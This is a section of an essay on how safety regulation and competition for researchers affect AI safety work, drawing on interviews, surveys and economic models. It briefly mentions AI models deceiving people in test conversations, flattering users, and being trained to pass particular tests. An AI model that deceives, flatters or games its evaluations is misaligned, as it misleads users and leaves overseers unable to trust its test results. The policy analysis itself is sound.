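### What AI workers say

The most relevant study of people who build AI suggests that they have kept their concern about harm. *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026), a preprint from the University of Manchester, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers in startups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. The engineers were aware of the harm AI could do and often wanted to work responsibly, but had little influence over what happened. One said that all the concerns were valid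 but "none of them get raised".

Vlasceanu and colleagues give five reasons for this in their preprint. Responsibility is spread so widely that many engineers are far removed from the people who use their work. Companies leave ethical questions to tools and checkboxes. Leaders reward speed more than rigour. Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation. Companies also ask engineers for ethical judgements they haven't been trained to make. The preprint calls the result "compliance theatre", which is close to ritual compliance, and argues that more ethics training won't fix it.

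Of these five reasons, only the wearing down of motivation is a loss of concern, and the preprint attributes it to commercial pressure, not scores. The checkboxes most resemble a metric, but their main fault in this account is that they replace action by people who still care. The interviews could miss a loss of concern, though, because people who agree to be interviewed about ethics probably care more than average, and few engineers would admit to having stopped caring. Interviews also rely on memory to show change over time. And most of these engineers were not alignment researchers, whose whole job is safety.

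*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports that 82 percent of AI workers in a survey had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent said they feared losing equity.

The survey came from Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. Three months earlier, Harrison Dupré (2026) had reported in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that the firm pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with computer-generated faces. The firm also has a good reason to produce striking numbers, because its business depends on press coverage. The figure could still be roughly right, but it needs confirmation from a source that doesn't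 benefit from the publicity.

The question was also broader than the headline. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a worker who once said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim would count among the 82 percent. Even if every number is correct, the survey is poor evidence of crowding out. Fear of losing equity discourages speaking up through an ordinary price effect, which can happen without any loss of concern for safety. In the same survey, 72 percent said they would support a pause in work on AI capabilities, which suggests that they were still worried.

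Other reports also suggest that the worry has lasted. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant safety concerns among staff at leading AI companies. In July 2026, senior staff at AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle, 2026). More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it was widening dangerously fast (*Anthropic and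 OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

People who build AI systems have kept voicing concern since the first AI laws. But those who sign letters and talk to reporters are the ones most likely to be worried, and nobody has followed the same researchers from before a safety score to after it. Researchers can also be worried without acting on it. Qureshi describes an interviewee who has held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading AI companies who acknowledge the risks and keep building anyway. Similarly, a researcher could sign an open letter in July even though she has stopped spending her evenings on odd test results.

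### Competition for researchers

Commercial pressure could weaken safety work even if no regulator scored AI developers. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, that the leading companies are too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. The heads of these companies were also urging caution by then.

Bénabou and Tirole's paper on bonus culture shows how competition for workers can push employers toward performance pay. Suppose company A offers every researcher a flat $200,000, and company B offers $100,000 plus $15,000 for each unit of measured output. At B, a researcher who produces ten units would earn $250,000, and one who produces five would earn $175,000. The first moves to B and the second stays at A, so the researchers sort themselves by output even though neither company could tell them apart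 beforehand. To keep its best people, A has to offer performance pay as well, and B may respond by raising its rate.

Each company can see that the bonuses draw effort away from work nobody measures, but a company that cuts them on its own will lose its most productive staff. Bénabou and Tirole find that under perfect competition, performance pay always ends up higher than is good for society. In the plant engineer's example, raising the weight on measured work from 1 to 1.5 would cut her unmeasured effort from 0.67 to 0.33, even though she cares as much as before. When Bénabou and Tirole write that competition destroys "work ethics", they mean that people do less beyond their own material interest, not that they stop wanting to do the right thing.

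The paper's evidence comes mostly from finance and executives. When the US deregulated banking, bonuses rose and fixed pay fell. As hedge funds lured staff away from the big investment banks, the banks moved into riskier business. Trading on their own account grew from under 20 percent of their revenue in 1998 to 45 percent in 2006. Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that a bank that didn't follow the others would have lost its staff, and that managing risk became less important in many companies.

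AI companies also compete hard for a small number of very productive researchers, so the same thing could easily happen there, with capability results as the measured task and safety as the unmeasured one. If competition is the main cause, unscored safety work should shrink even at companies that no regulator grades, and shrink most where rivals poach the most staff. A regulator's score could make this worse by giving employers another measure to tie pay to, but it could also help a little by getting some safety work rewarded.

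The result also depends on how workers differ. When Bénabou and Tirole assume that everyone is equally productive at the measured task but some care more about the unmeasured one, competition either helps or makes no difference. A company that mainly wants researchers who take safety seriously has no reason to raise performance pay to attract them. In the main model, some competition is also better than none, because a single dominant employer would set incentives too low for many of its workers.

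### A weak rule that backfires without changing anyone's motives

A badly placed safety rule can reduce safety even among companies that care only about money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer decides how much to invest, the specialist builds on the result, and they share the revenue.

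In the simplest case, which appears in another version of the paper, the developer and the specialist invest only in safety. The developer brings the system's safety to level d, and the specialist raises it to a final level s. They split revenue of s evenly, and each pays the square of what it adds. The developer earns 0.5s − d², and the specialist earns 0.5s − (s − d)². Without a rule, each adds 0.25.

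| Minimum safety level set by the regulator | Developer's level (d) | Final level (s) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 for the developer only | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Requiring the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4 lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 with or without its help, so it stops investing and takes its half of the revenue. The specialist does just enough to comply because it still makes a small profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in the same way, by up to a quarter.

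A fall in safety work after regulation is not enough to show crowding out, even when the regulation caused the fall. A researcher at the developer would see safety budgets disappear soon after the new law and might well blame the law for ending the company's commitment to safety, although nobody in the model had any such commitment to begin with.

Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when the rule covers only the developer, which is some reassurance about laws aimed at the companies that train the most advanced models. The strong rule on both companies works best, because each would like to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law gives it a reason for that trust. But the model assumes the regulator can measure safety perfectly, so these results can't show what would happen to work that no one can measure.

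### The case for scoring developers

The case for outside scores starts from the premise that conviction can achieve little inside a company in a hurry. A safety researcher who wants to delay a release has only her arguments to set against the revenue a product manager expects from launching on time. If the law blocks a model that fails its tests, she no longer has to persuade him that safety matters, only that the model would fail. The engineers in the Manchester interviews lacked this kind of influence. The staff who signed the open letter in July were asking for outside pressure on their own employers, so they presumably didn't see government control as an insult, though they asked for a slowdown rather than a score.

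Rules can also protect a careful company from rivals that cut corners. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) discusses social, economic and legal incentives for maintaining high safety standards, and notes that legal penalties could sharply reduce some developers' temptation to abandon them. If a company spends an extra three months on testing while its competitor releases straight away, the careful company may lose customers and then the money for its safety team. A researcher who watches this happen could become cynical even without any metric. Requiring both companies to test for the extra three months may preserve her concern for safety by showing her that acting on it doesn't have to put her company at a disadvantage.

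Over time, rules may also create norms. Staff who have always had to test for deception before a release may come to see a company that doesn't as incompetent, the way most drivers now see people who don't wear seat belts. The law would then strengthen the concern for safety that Frey fears it might weaken. This takes years and works best for tasks that are easy to name; a norm of noticing things nobody has thought of is harder to imagine.

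Some economists would rely more on profit than on conviction to make AI safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that businesses bear costs when the AI they use is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Its provider then has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody there cares about it, and competition among the businesses generally increases that investment. Audits and fines raise it further without public money, but they reduce profits and could slow the use of AI. The paper's analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. This is a serious gap because a hospital will pay to avoid a chatbot that gives patients bad advice, but it has much less reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

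*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. Without such a requirement, it argues, competing AI companies mostly plan to deal with catastrophic risk when it arises, and their managers favour short-term revenue. If that is right, there may be less concern for safety to crowd out than Frey's followers suppose, at least among the people who set budgets.

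How much lost concern a regulator should accept depends on how much unmeasured work adds to safety compared with measured work. In the plant engineer's example, a metric that doesn't reduce her concern makes the plant safer overall if a unit of unmeasured effort adds less than twice as much safety as a unit of measured effort. If the metric lowers her concern to 0.7, the plant becomes safer only if unmeasured effort adds less than about 1.2 times as much.

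A regulator could reasonably accept some loss of researchers' concern for safety in exchange for better scores on a known failure, such as flattering users, especially at a company that was barely testing for it. That trade might not be worthwhile for failures that nobody has described yet. Discovering one of them might prevent more harm than years of better test scores, and AI agents can already do much of the work of raising the scores.

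### Design choices and what they cost

The evidence on motivation favours making the company bear the consequences of a score without tying any individual researcher's pay to it. Control is most likely to feel personal when it comes from a researcher's manager, and a personal bonus is also the surest way to shift her time towards the tests. A company can still fund the test work properly and make someone responsible for it.

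Keeping the score out of decisions about researchers' pay and promotion gives up much of the price effect, so dull but necessary tests may get less attention. It may also be hard to sustain, because a manager who knows the score can let it influence a promotion without writing it down. And if the company pays large bonuses for new capabilities and none for safety, able people have a reason to leave the safety team. The company could cut the capability bonuses instead, but then it might lose those researchers to a rival. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an industry-wide legal cap on bonuses would solve this only if employers didn't find another way to compete. AI companies could, for example, grant more shares, which also tie a researcher's wealth to the next launch.

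Researchers should also have a say in what a regulator measures. British family doctors, whose union negotiated their scheme, seem to have kept most of their motivation. American nuclear plants that shaped their own safety groups made better use of them, although those plants were probably better run to begin with. Researchers know which tests a model can pass without being safe, so their involvement should also improve the tests.

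Consulting researchers about the measures takes time from people who have little to spare. It also creates a conflict of interest, because they work for the companies being scored and may favour measures on which their employer already does well. A regulator could try to offset this by including academics and researchers from several companies. But experts often disagree about which safety research matters, so the talks could be slow, and those who lose the argument may resent the result more than if nobody had asked them.

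Where possible, researchers should get test results in a form they can use. A team that sees only a score of 64 learns mainly that it has failed. A list of the 20 conversations in which the model deceived someone gives a curious researcher something to investigate. Deci's students kept their interest in the puzzles when he gave them praise instead of money. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) applies the theory that grew out of that work to AI developers. According to this theory, people become more intrinsically motivated when they feel more competent and autonomous. Detailed feedback could strengthen both feelings, as long as the team decides how to respond to it.

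Feedback without consequences is easy to ignore, and the most careless company will probably ignore it first. Detailed results also help a company train its model to pass those particular tests, so the regulator would have to keep writing new ones. And once managers see every team's results, they can start ranking the teams by them. The regulator could send the details only to the researchers who need them and publish just whether the model passed, but the public would then know much less about how safe the model is.
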